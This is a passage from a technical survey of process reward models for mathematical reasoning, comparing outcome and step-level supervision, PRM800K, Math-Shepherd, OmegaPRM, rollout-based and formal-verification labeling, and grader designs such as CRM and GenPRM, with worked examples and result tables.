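Part of the gap comes from how the labels work. The line "With $b$ boys there are $2b$ girls, so $3b = 24$" opens both solution A (outcome label 1) and solution D (outcome label 0). If most solutions with this opening reach 16, the ORM's best prediction after the first line is a high score for both. For D, a high score contradicts the outcome label but matches the step label, because the line is correct.

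The last step is a stricter test because the two kinds of label differ there only on false positives. The ORM's scores still matched the step labels more often, so it must have scored more than half of the false positives low, even though its training data labelled such solutions correct. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model can recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer and compare it with the solution's answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. If most solutions like B reached 16, an ORM would learn to score them highly.

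This could explain why training on the ORM's scores worked better than training on the answers the ORM was meant to predict. Without human-written solutions, training on the scores lowered trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% and final-answer error from 16.6% to 13.8%. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that the kind of label and the kind of reward model are separate choices. A model that scores every step can therefore be trained without step labels.

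### PRM800K

Lightman's team at OpenAI asked the narrower question of which kind of supervision produces the more reliable grader. They used the supervision to train only reward models. A single model, fine-tuned from GPT-4, wrote all the solutions in the main experiment, and the team never used the reward models' scores to train it. They had fine-tuned this generator for one epoch on its own solutions with correct answers, a small amount of RFT meant only to teach it to write one step per line.

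Human annotators gave each step one of three labels:

- **Neutral** means that the step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, but makes no progress. "We need to find the number of girls" would be neutral.
- **Positive** means that the step also moves towards the solution, as $3b = 24$ does.
- **Negative** covers everything else, such as "girls are one third of the class".

Annotators knew the correct answer but saw no reference solution, because the team didn't want to bias them towards one method. They stopped labeling at the first step they marked negative. For a correct solution, the step labels and the outcome label therefore both indicate that everything is right. For a wrong one, the step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

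The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team mostly showed annotators *convincing wrong-answer solutions*, which had a wrong final answer but a high score from the latest PRM, rather than a random sample of the generator's solutions. They chose these because the PRM must have scored at least one step in each wrongly. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end in the correct answer, but 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct.

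The trained PRM scores a solution by the probability that all its steps are correct, computed as a product:

$$\text{score}(y) = \prod_t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted probability that step $t$ is positive or neutral. The product favours short solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, and twenty give 0.67, although no single step in the longer solution looks worse. In practice this mattered little. Taking the lowest step score instead gave 77.6% on the test problems, compared with 78.2% for the product, and counting neutral steps as negative gave 77.4% with the product and 77.8% with the minimum.

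### How the graders compared

Lightman and colleagues tested each reward model by best-of-1860 on the 500 problems now called MATH-500. The PRM's choices were correct on 78.2% of the problems and the ORM's on 72.4%, while majority voting reached 69.6%. The PRM led at every number of samples, and its lead grew with more samples. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the PRM's accuracy held steady as samples were added, but the ORM's fell slightly, as Cobbe and colleagues had seen with their verifier.

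A program graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so the 78.2% may include solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The PRM also made mistakes, such as accepting a wrong count in a probability problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solution counted five ways out of 30 for the bags to end up the same, one for each colour. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice moved and can return either.

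The team also tested both graders on recent exams in other subjects, with 100 samples per question. The text gives 224 questions, but the four rows of the table add up to 234.

| Test | Questions | ORM (%) | PRM (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |
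| All | 234 | 63.8 | 72.9 | 61.3 |

The PRM's overall lead over the ORM was nine points, larger than on MATH. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, so it transferred poorly to these tests. It beat voting overall only because of the AMC problems, which were the most similar to its training data. On those problems, the PRM's lead over the ORM was only four points.

### A controlled comparison

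The gap between the PRM's 78.2% and the ORM's 72.4% doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two reward models trained on different solutions. The ORM trained on about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while the PRM's were deliberately chosen. The ORM's labels also contained errors that the PRM's did not, because answer checking marks a solution correct even when it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

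Repeating the experiment with people would have cost too much, so the team used the large PRM as a substitute annotator for much smaller models, pre-trained with about 200 times less compute than GPT-4. They trained three kinds of reward model on identical solutions, using between 1 and 200 per problem. They treated a step as wrong if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative. If the large PRM judged the four solutions to the class problem correctly, the labels would be:

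| Solution | Answer check | Large PRM, one label per solution | Large PRM, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | correct | all steps correct |
| B | correct | wrong | step 1 wrong |
| C | wrong | wrong | step 1 wrong |
| D | wrong | wrong | step 1 correct, step 2 wrong |

In best-of-500 tests, graders trained on step labels beat those trained on either kind of whole-solution label at every dataset size. Training on the large PRM's whole-solution labels also worked noticeably better than training on labels from answer checking. So it helped both to catch false positives such as B and to locate the first error, as in D. Lightman and colleagues consider the large PRM's whole-solution labels the fairer baseline for outcome supervision, because they think false positives are unusually common in MATH. This experiment is the paper's best evidence that step labels train better graders,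 though it depends on the large PRM's labels resembling human labels.

### Active learning: choosing what to label

Human labels are expensive, so the choice of solutions to label matters. *Active learning* uses a partly trained model to make that choice. The OpenAI team tested their preference for convincing mistakes in the same small-scale setup. They trained a selector PRM on one solution per problem, then used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. They labelled a set made up of 80% the highest-scoring wrong-answer solutions and 20% the highest-scoring solutions that remained, whether right or wrong.

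"Let's Verify Step by Step" estimates that this selection was 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection, based on trend lines fitted to accuracy against the number of labelled solutions. The largest selected dataset fell slightly below its line, possibly because choosing 200 of 1,000 candidates left little room for selection. Retraining the selector along the way made the process unstable and brought no benefit, although the team had retrained their PRM repeatedly while collecting PRM800K.

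Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, select solutions for labeling by how uncertain the PRM is about them, instead of selecting wrong solutions that it rates highly. They halved the number of labels without losing accuracy, though the labels came from a reasoning model rather than human annotators.

### How common false positives are

The value of reading the steps depends on how often right answers come with wrong reasoning. The widest human count comes from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first error in solutions by twelve open models of the Qwen and Llama families. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share with a wrong step was:

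| Problems | False positives (%) |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5 |
| MATH | 18.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8 |

The rate rose with difficulty for every model. The figures cover only clear cases, because the team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three annotators, out of a maximum of five, agreed.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, also found that false positives became more common as problems got harder, even though they ignored minor slips that didn't affect the answer. Drawing more samples and choosing among them didn't eliminate false positives. Specialisation mattered more than size on AIME, where a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model had a lower false-positive rate than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B, which skipped steps and made more logical errors.

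False positives inflate pass@k the most, because with enough attempts, at least one will probably reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on final answers. Its pass@1024 on AIME 2024 was about 58% when only the answer had to be correct, but 26.7% when the reasoning also had to be sound.

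"Miracle steps" are sudden jumps to a correct result that the earlier steps don't justify. They made up 21 of the 131 flaws the team classified, fewer than the 34 cases of algebra done without checking its conditions, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. The team suspects that the model has partly memorized answers from pre-training. When the team had it answer without writing any steps, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other false positives.

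More capable models make such errors less often. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems on which every correct answer from their small model had been a false positive, and gave them to leading models of the time. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The team chose these problems because they tend to produce false positives, so the rates would be lower on ordinary tests.

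For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), former olympiad contestants graded full solutions to MathArena's final-answer problems. Requiring a valid proof reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. GPT-5.5's near-perfect USAMO proofs suggest that frontier models now seldom make reasoning errors on competition problems. Such errors are still a problem for developers who train small models on solutions those models generate.

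### Why the two studies disagree

The DeepMind and OpenAI results seem to conflict because they measure different things. DeepMind's 23.5% and 22.3% are for two ways of training a solver, neither of which used step labels. OpenAI's 72.4% and 78.2% are for two graders choosing among one solver's solutions. The DeepMind comparison that corresponds to OpenAI's is between the SFT model with an ORM and the same model with a PRM, which had final-answer errors of 14.8% and 14.1%. That difference is within the margin of error for 1,319 test problems.

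Even on this comparison, the PRM's advantage was much larger at OpenAI. Lightman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the number of labels. DeepMind's PRM was trained on 1,560 labelled solutions, and PRM800K has nearly 50 times as many. DeepMind's ORM was trained on some 680,000, with 96 for each of about 7,100 problems. Because the PRM's labelled set was so small, the team started it from the ORM's weights and used a low learning rate, so it's unsurprising that the two performed alike.

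Difficulty probably matters as well. With a false-positive rate of 3.5%, as in ProcessBench's GSM8K solutions, a correct final answer almost always comes from correct reasoning. At a rate of 18.8%, nearly one in five of an ORM's positive labels is misleading. Negative labels also become less informative on hard problems. Most solutions to these problems contain an error, so marking another one wrong adds little unless the label shows where the error is. The two studies can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of label volume, because OpenAI changed both at once, along with the base model.

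Only DeepMind measured whether the chosen solutions were sound, and only DeepMind trained a solver on a PRM's scores. That solver did no better than one trained on an ORM's scores, with a final-answer error of 12.9% against 12.7% and a trace error of 3.8% against 3.4%. This is weak evidence against using step labels to train solvers, because the PRM was trained on so few of them. OpenAI's better grader is not direct evidence that step labels help train solvers, because OpenAI did not train a solver on its scores.

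## Step labels without annotators: sampled continuations and tree search

A developer with new problems or a very different model may need step labels that PRM800K doesn't provide. To get them, a model can continue the partial solution several times from each step, and an answer checker can grade the results. If most continuations reach the known answer, the steps so far are probably good. If none do, the steps probably contain a mistake. *Self-Explore* found its "first pits" this way. Researchers call each continuation a *rollout* and the model that writes it the *completer*. The procedure is a form of *Monte Carlo estimation*, which means estimating a quantity by random sampling.

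### From success counts to labels

Suppose $K$ out of $N$ rollouts from step $t$ end in the known answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual ways to turn this count into a label:

$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{K}{N} \qquad\qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } K = 0 \end{cases}$$

If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is 1. A PRM can train on either with the usual cross-entropy loss.

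Solution B shows what can go wrong. Suppose the completer continues it eight times from each step:

| Solution B up to | Rollouts ending in 16 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: girls are one third of the class | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Step 2: one third of 24 is 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Step 3: 24 − 8 = 16, so there are 16 girls | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |

Most rollouts from step 1 arrive at 8 girls, but one of them corrects the error, or subtracts from 24 as B does. One correct answer is enough for a hard label of 1, so the false step gets the same label as a sound one. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) show a real case in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, where the completer reaches the right answer despite an obvious error in step 6.

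A correct step can also be labeled incorrect, because the completer makes its own mistakes, as *SCAN* (2025) points out, and may fail in every rollout. More rollouts make this rarer, but they also give the completer more chances to recover from a wrong step. If each rollout has a 10% chance of recovering, the chance that a wrong step gets a hard label of 1 is 57% with eight rollouts and 81% with sixteen.

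Soft labels avoid this problem but are noisy. At a true success rate of 0.5, eight rollouts give a standard error of 0.18. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends treating the result as a count, $K$ successes in $N$ trials, instead of as the true probability. If the PRM outputs a single score and $N$ is the same at every step, this makes no difference to training, because the log-likelihood of the count is the usual loss multiplied by $-N$, plus a constant. It can matter when $N$ varies, or when the PRM also predicts how reliable its score is.

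### Future success is not correctness

The success rate estimates the *value* of a partial solution, meaning the probability that the completer $\pi$ will reach the right answer from there:

$$V^{\pi}(x, s_{1:t}) = P_{\pi}(\text{final answer correct} \mid x, s_{1:t})$$

*Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) notes that this estimate is unbiased, so more rollouts bring it closer to the value. More rollouts don't establish whether the step is correct, because value and correctness are different quantities. After the false step "Girls are one third of the class", a strong completer might still reach the right answer nine times in ten, while a weak one might never reach it. "24 is an even number" is true but hardly changes the chance of success, and a true step that begins a hopeless approach lowers it. The value also depends on all the steps so far, so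 a correct step that follows an error can still get a low label.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, makes the same distinction between PRMs, which should judge the current step, and value models, which predict success. Training a PRM on rollout labels in effect makes it a value model. Such a model may be adequate for choosing among finished solutions by how likely their answers are to be correct, but it is poorly suited to finding mistakes.

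### Math-Shepherd

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled steps by value, defining a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They trained 7B and 13B models on GSM8K and MATH and sampled 15 solutions per training problem from each model. After removing duplicates, they had about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They used LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model, to generate eight rollouts from every step. They chose hard labels because a language model can learn them as two special tokens, with no change to its design.

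They trained an ORM and a PRM on these solutions, using LLaMA2-70B for GSM8K and LLemma-34B for MATH. The PRM, also called Math-Shepherd, scores a solution by its lowest step score. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 with 256 samples per problem. In the last two columns, each solution's vote is weighted by its score.

| Generator | Majority vote | ORM | Math-Shepherd | Vote weighted by ORM | Vote weighted by Math-Shepherd |
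|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 88.0 / 39.4 | 91.8 / 40.4 | 93.2 / 44.5 | 92.0 / 42.0 | 92.4 / 45.2 |
| LLemma-34B | 82.6 / 44.2 | 90.0 / 43.7 | 90.9 / 46.0 | 89.6 / 45.4 | 89.7 / 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 88.2 / 45.4 | 92.6 / 45.3 | 93.3 / 47.0 | 92.4 / 47.0 | 92.5 / 48.1 |

The PRM beat the ORM by about one point on GSM8K and by two to four on MATH-500, so its advantage was larger on harder problems, as it is with human labels. The comparison is cleaner than OpenAI's main one, in which the two graders trained on different solutions. With weighted voting, though, the PRM's lead for DeepSeek-67B on MATH-500 is only 1.1 points, which is too small to be strong evidence on 500 problems.

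As the number of candidate solutions grew, accuracy rose with 70B reward models but fell with 7B ones. Using a small reward model to judge a large generator's solutions worked worse than majority voting.

Wang, Li and colleagues also report that their PRM beat one trained on PRM800K. However, their dataset was four times as large, and its solutions came from open models similar to the ones they tested, while those in PRM800K came from a GPT-4 model. The result therefore doesn't show that rollout labels are better than human labels for the same solutions.

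To check the labels, the team annotated 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With LLaMA2-70B as completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at four rollouts. Accuracy declined with more rollouts, which the team attributes to false positives, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. The labels in the training data are probably less than 86% accurate, because the completer was a 7B model and most of the solutions were to harder MATH problems. Labels were also less accurate when the team removed the test questions from the completers' training data, so labels for unfamiliar problems may be worse still.

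The team then used a Mistral-7B version of the PRM as a reward in PPO, giving the policy a reward at the end of every step. They compared this with RFT, using eight samples per question, and with PPO on an ORM's score for the whole solution. All models started from fine-tuning on MetaMathQA. Accuracy on GSM8K and on the full MATH test set, with one answer per problem, was:

| Training | Mistral-7B (%) | LLaMA2-7B (%) |
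|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 77.9 / 28.6 | 66.6 / 19.2 |
| RFT | 79.0 / 29.9 | 68.5 / 19.9 |
| PPO with ORM | 81.8 / 31.3 | 70.8 / 20.8 |
| Step-by-step PPO with Math-Shepherd | 84.1 / 33.0 | 73.2 / 21.6 |

For Mistral-7B, step-by-step PPO gained 6.2 points on GSM8K and 4.4 on MATH, but PPO with the ORM achieved more than half of each gain. RFT's weak results may be specific to this setup, since MetaMathQA already includes solutions collected in a similar way. The experiment also lacks a PPO run rewarded directly by the answer checker, although the training problems had known answers.

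After PPO, the PRM was less useful for choosing among Mistral's solutions. Before PPO, selecting solutions with the PRM scored 37.3% on MATH-500, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After PPO, it scored 41.1%, below majority voting's 42.3%. The team thinks the PRM was too weak to judge the improved model.

### OmegaPRM: finding the first error by binary search

With eight rollouts per step, a 16-step solution takes 128 rollouts to label. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced this cost with a method called OmegaPRM. Since a PRM can learn from labels that stop at the first error, they only need to find that error:

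1. Take a solution with a wrong final answer and sample rollouts from its midpoint.
2. If at least one reaches the known answer, treat the first half as sound and search the second half. If none does, search the first half.
3. Repeat until one step remains.

Each check halves the number of candidate steps, so a solution with $M$ steps needs about $\log_2 M$ checks. A 16-step solution needs four checks, or 32 rollouts. In the paper's example, the success rate is 0.25 after step 4, 0.5 after step 6 and 0 after step 7, so three checks identify step 7 as the first error.

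The search can be no more accurate than the hard labels it relies on. If step 3 is wrong but one rollout from the midpoint still reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the second half and labels step 3 correct.

OmegaPRM also keeps the rollouts. Any of them that ends in a wrong answer can be the next solution to search, so the partial solutions form a tree with many branches. To choose the next rollout, the team favours wrong answers that start from promising partial solutions, much as OpenAI's annotators concentrated on convincing mistakes. The priority is

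$$Q = 0.5^{\,1-v} \times 0.9^{\,\ell/500}$$

where $v$ is the success rate at the point where the rollout starts and $\ell$ its length in tokens. A wrong 250-token rollout gets a priority of 0.87 if seven of eight rollouts from that point succeeded, and 0.52 if only one did. A separate bonus favours points that the search has seldom visited.

With the same amount of compute, labelling every step produced 200,000 examples and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, of which the team used 1.5 million. Binary search cuts the number of checks only about fourfold for a 16-step solution, so much of this 75-fold gain probably comes from reusing rollouts. But examples from one tree share many of their opening steps, so the gain in information is much smaller than 75-fold.

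Luo and colleagues report that OmegaPRM, combined with weighted voting, raised a fine-tuned Gemini Pro from 51% to 69.4% on MATH-500. Plain majority voting over 64 samples reached 67.2%, so the PRM added 2.2 points. A PRM trained on PRM800K reached 67.6%, and one trained on Math-Shepherd's data did no better than voting. For Gemma 2 27B, majority voting reached 54.7%, the PRM800K model 57.2%, the Math-Shepherd model 57.4% and OmegaPRM 58.2%.

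The team trained on soft labels, even though the search uses hard ones. In a small test of judging individual steps, accuracy was 70.1% with soft labels and 63.3% with hard labels. Math-Shepherd found no substantial difference between the two, but it measured how well the PRM chose among whole solutions.

### Spending rollouts where they help

Sun and colleagues' method, EpicPRM, addresses the problem of recovery by comparing the success rate after a step with the rate from the problem alone:

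$$C_t = \frac{V(x, s_{1:t})}{V(x)}$$

A step counts as correct only if this ratio is above 0.5. In the class problem, the model succeeds 40% of the time from the problem alone and 12.5% of the time after B's first step. The ratio is 0.31, so the false step now gets the label "wrong". A completer that recovers from errors more easily would still push the ratio above 0.5. The actual method also weights rollouts by a measure of their probability.

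EpicPRM also changes where the binary search starts, because errors tend to come earlier on harder problems. It varies the number of rollouts too, starting with 16 and sampling more until each completer has more than ten successes or reaches a limit. On 800 wrong solutions averaging ten steps, checking steps in order took 5.3 checks per solution and ordinary binary search took 3.3, almost exactly $\log_2 10$. The saving is modest because checking in order can stop at the first error. EpicPRM needed nearly as many checks as binary search but about half as many rollouts. The completers generated 76.7 million tokens when checking in order, 42.5 million with binary search and 27.3 million with EpicPRM.

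Sun and colleagues labelled 50,000 steps and trained the same 1.5B model separately on these and on each of two older datasets. They tested each resulting PRM by best-of-128 selection among Gemma 2 9B's solutions to MATH-500 problems, and on ProcessBench. ProcessBench's F1 score is the harmonic mean of a PRM's accuracy at finding the first error in flawed solutions and its accuracy at accepting error-free ones.

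| Training data | Best-of-128, MATH-500 (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K (human) | 62.2 | 41.1 |
| EpicPRM (rollouts) | 61.8 | 35.5 |
| Math-Shepherd (rollouts) | 55.8 | 26.6 |

EpicPRM's labels were about as good as human labels for choosing answers but worse for locating errors, as expected if rollouts measure value. The exception was GSM8K, where the PRM trained on human labels had the lowest F1 of the three. The lack of GSM8K problems in PRM800K doesn't by itself explain this, because EpicPRM's data has none either.

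Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, adapt the number of rollouts to the uncertainty of each estimate. Their method, Adaptive Monte Carlo Search, starts with six rollouts per step and allows up to 32. It groups the rollouts by length and by how confidently the model wrote them, then samples more in the groups with the least certain success rates. On average, it used 20 rollouts for steps with success rates between 0.4 and 0.6, and about seven for steps below 0.2 or above 0.8. The standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, or 0.11 for both 20 rollouts at $p = 0.5$ and seven at $p = 0.1$. A fixed 16 rollouts per step would give 0.125 and 0.075, which means too many rollouts go to the clear cases. This allocation suits the soft labels the team used, but for hard labels the difficult cases are those with success rates near zero, where one more rollout can change the label.

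Ma and colleagues report up to 76.2% on MATH-500 for a PRM trained on 200,000 of these examples, but they write that the training problems came from MATH-500 and GSM8K. If so, the MATH-500 scores are not a fair test. On OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, with four generators, the PRM's best-of-N results ranged from 0.3 points below the best competing grader to 3.2 points above it.

### Labels without rollouts

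A language model can also estimate its chance of success without writing any rollouts, by computing how probable it finds the known answer before and after a step. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, subtract the average change for $J$ plausible wrong answers $\tilde{a}_j$ from the change for the right answer $a^*$:

$$r_t = \log \frac{p(a^* \mid x, s_t)}{p(a^* \mid x)} - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log \frac{p(\tilde{a}_j \mid x, s_t)}{p(\tilde{a}_j \mid x)}$$

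Suppose the model initially assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 to the answers 16, 12 and 8. If A's first step changes these to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, its score is $0.69 + 0.80 \approx 1.50$. If B's first step changes them to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, its score is $-1.39 - 0.51 = -1.90$. The team rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and uses them as soft labels.

Labelling took 84% less time and 98% fewer generated tokens than running eight rollouts per step. The resulting PRM had an average F1 of 34.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for one trained on the team's own rollout labels. The published Math-Shepherd model scores 31.5, so the rollout baseline may have been weak. On the MATH part of the benchmark, the AUROC for telling correct steps from wrong ones was nearly the same, at 0.765 and 0.759. Removing the wrong-answer term lowered the AUROC to 0.419, which is worse than guessing. Scores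 for early steps were noisy. Using rollouts for only the first step raised the average F1 to 36.8 and still took 70% less time than full rollouts. Like rollouts, the method needs a known answer and measures progress towards that answer instead of correctness.

Formal tools can check correctness directly. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FoVer, a method in which a model writes solutions in a formal language and either Z3, a logic solver, or Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, labels each step. In one example, the task is to decide whether C follows from three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. The model's first step derives B from A and "A implies B". The solver looks for a case in which both premises hold and B is false, finds none, and labels the step valid. The second step derives C from B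 and "A implies B". The solver finds a case in which both hold and C is false, so it labels the step invalid. The step cites the wrong premise, but C does follow from the full set, so rollouts from this step could easily succeed.

FoVer needs one model call to write each solution and none to label it, whereas typical rollout labels need eight calls per step. Kamoi and colleagues produced 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong, from logic exercises and proofs about GSM8K-level problems. Training on these steps raised AUROC on ProcessBench from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B, even though ProcessBench's solutions are in ordinary language. The gains were smaller when the PRMs chose among seven sampled solutions per problem. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 53.0% to 54.7% for Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% for Qwen. The PRM could also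 be too strict. For example, it lowered the score of a step that rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which was harmless in that solution.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, create the errors themselves. They start from a chain of logical steps that a symbolic prover has verified, corrupt one step, and use the prover to check that the new step is invalid. They then recompute all the later steps as if the corrupted step were true, and translate both chains into ordinary language. This procedure could turn solution A into solution D by replacing $b = 8$ with $b = 6$ and recomputing the final answer as 12. Because they choose which step to corrupt, they know where the first error is without relying on a completer.

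Using the resulting PRM to choose among eight samples raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on seven logic and language benchmarks from 52.8% to 59.1%. The PRM transferred less well to mathematics. Average F1 on ProcessBench was 4.1 for the untrained model, 10.0 after training on 5,000 examples, and 19.2 after training on 20,000, still below the scores of the PRMs trained on rollouts. Chi and Wang generate their errors from templates, which may not cover the mistakes models make when they write freely.

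## Step-grading models: their designs and tests of their accuracy

Developers can train very different graders on the same step labels. The simplest PRM reads a solution and outputs a score for each step. Other PRMs link the scores of successive steps, or write a critique before judging.

### A scoring head

Most PRMs start from an ordinary language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with a *scoring head*, a small layer that outputs one number. They read that number at the last token of each step. The usual loss on the scores $r_t$ is the cross-entropy given earlier, summed over a solution's $T$ steps.

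Solution D sets up $3b = 24$ and then writes $b = 6$. If labelling stops at the first error, its labels are 1 and 0. If the PRM gives these steps scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the loss is 0.46. If it gives the false step 0.8 instead, the loss is 1.71.

A close variant keeps the original layer and trains the model to answer "Yes" or "No" after each step. The probability of "Yes" is the score. Both versions take little compute to run, because the model reads the whole solution in one pass without generating any text.

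### Scores that depend on one another

A process reward model (PRM) with a scoring head takes the earlier steps as input when it scores a step. But its loss has a separate term for each step, and no term relates a step's score to the previous step's score or to the final answer.

PQM, a method by Li and Li, trains on the order of the steps. It treats a step's score as a *Q-value*, the prospect of success after taking that step, and teaches the model to rank good steps above bad ones. The survey by Zheng and colleagues gives the general form of such a loss for a better step $u$ and a worse step $v$:

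$$L = -\log \sigma\big(f(u) - f(v)\big)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two raw scores, so scores of 1.0 and −0.5 give the same loss, 0.20, as scores of 11 and 9.5. Scores for different problems may therefore end up on different scales.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, link the steps through the chain rule of probability. Their conditional reward model (CRM) predicts $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ goes wrong given that all earlier steps were right. The probability that the whole solution is right, and the probability that its first error is at step $z$, are then

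$$S_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t) \qquad\qquad P(z) = h_z \prod_{t<z}(1-h_t)$$

If CRM gives D's three steps $h$ values of 0.05, 0.70 and 0.20, then $S_T$ is 0.23 and the probability that the first error is at step 2 is 0.665. The loss is $-\log S_T$ if the solution's answer is right and $-\log(1-S_T) - \log P(z)$ if it is wrong.

Most of this loss is the ordinary PRM loss in another notation. With $r_t = 1-h_t$, the terms $-\log S_T$ and $-\log P(z)$ equal the cross-entropy with labels that stop at the first error. The new term is $-\log(1-S_T)$, which lowers the product of the scores when the answer is wrong. An ordinary PRM's loss has no such term, even though developers often multiply its scores at test time.

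Zhang's team trained all their graders on Math-Shepherd's data. When a 3B grader chose among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, accuracy was 49.2% with an ORM, 54.6% with an ordinary PRM, 55.8% with PQM and 56.6% with CRM. The differences among the last three are too small to mean much on 500 problems. CRM's advantage was clearer in *beam search*, where the grader scores unfinished solutions and the generator extends only the best few. In the largest search with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CRM reached 64.1%, PQM 61.1% and the ordinary PRM 60.1%. Beam search depends on comparing partial solutions, and CRM's running product has the same meaning for all of them.

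That product can only fall, so CRM can't represent a solution that makes a mistake and then corrects it, as reasoning models often do. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, add a way back. Their model predicts a *break* probability $\alpha_t$, that step $t$ spoils a sound argument, and a *repair* probability $\beta_t$, that it fixes a broken one. The probability that the argument is sound after step $t$ is

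$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

starting from $p_0 = 1$. Take a solution that sets up the equation, writes $b = 6$, and then notices the slip and corrects it. With break probabilities of 0.05, 0.8 and 0.1 and repair probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the score goes from 0.95 to 0.195 and back up to 0.90. Setting every repair probability to zero turns the formula into CRM's product, and the final score would be 0.17.

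PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so they contain few examples of corrected errors. Gan's team used a fifth of PRM800K and added three times as many solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. This label trains the final score, which in turn trains the predictions at every earlier step.

In beam search on MATH-500, a 4B grader of this kind reached 79.8% at the widest setting, 4.9 points more than a grader with the same base model but only outcome labels. Removing repair lowered average beam-search accuracy by 3.3 points. Step labels added almost nothing when choosing among finished solutions, where the full method averaged 74.4% and a version without them averaged 74.2%. They helped more with locating errors, raising the ProcessBench score from 56.2 to 65.8. Like a scoring head, the model needs only one pass per solution.

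### Graders that write a critique first

A scoring head grades a calculation without any written intermediate work, while *generative* graders can write out their reasoning first. *ScalePRM* (2025) compares three formats: one verdict on the final answer, a verdict on every step, and a written critique before each step's verdict. ThinkPRM also uses critiques and was fine-tuned on long chains of reasoning.

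GenPRM, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, developed, also writes and runs code. For each step it writes an analysis and a short Python script, reads the script's output, and then answers "Yes" or "No". For B's first line, the script might solve $3b = 24$ and show that the boys, not the girls, are one third of the class. Because critiques vary from one sample to the next, the grader can write $N$ of them and average the results:

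$$r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, s_{1:t}, c_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the $i$-th critique, including any code output. If three critiques lead to probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.4. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the step counts as wrong even though one critique approved it.

GenPRM's training labels come from rollouts. A step counts as good if the success rate after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before it. A larger model wrote the critiques. The team discarded about half of the solutions because a model judge's verdicts didn't match the rollout labels, which left only 23,000 examples.

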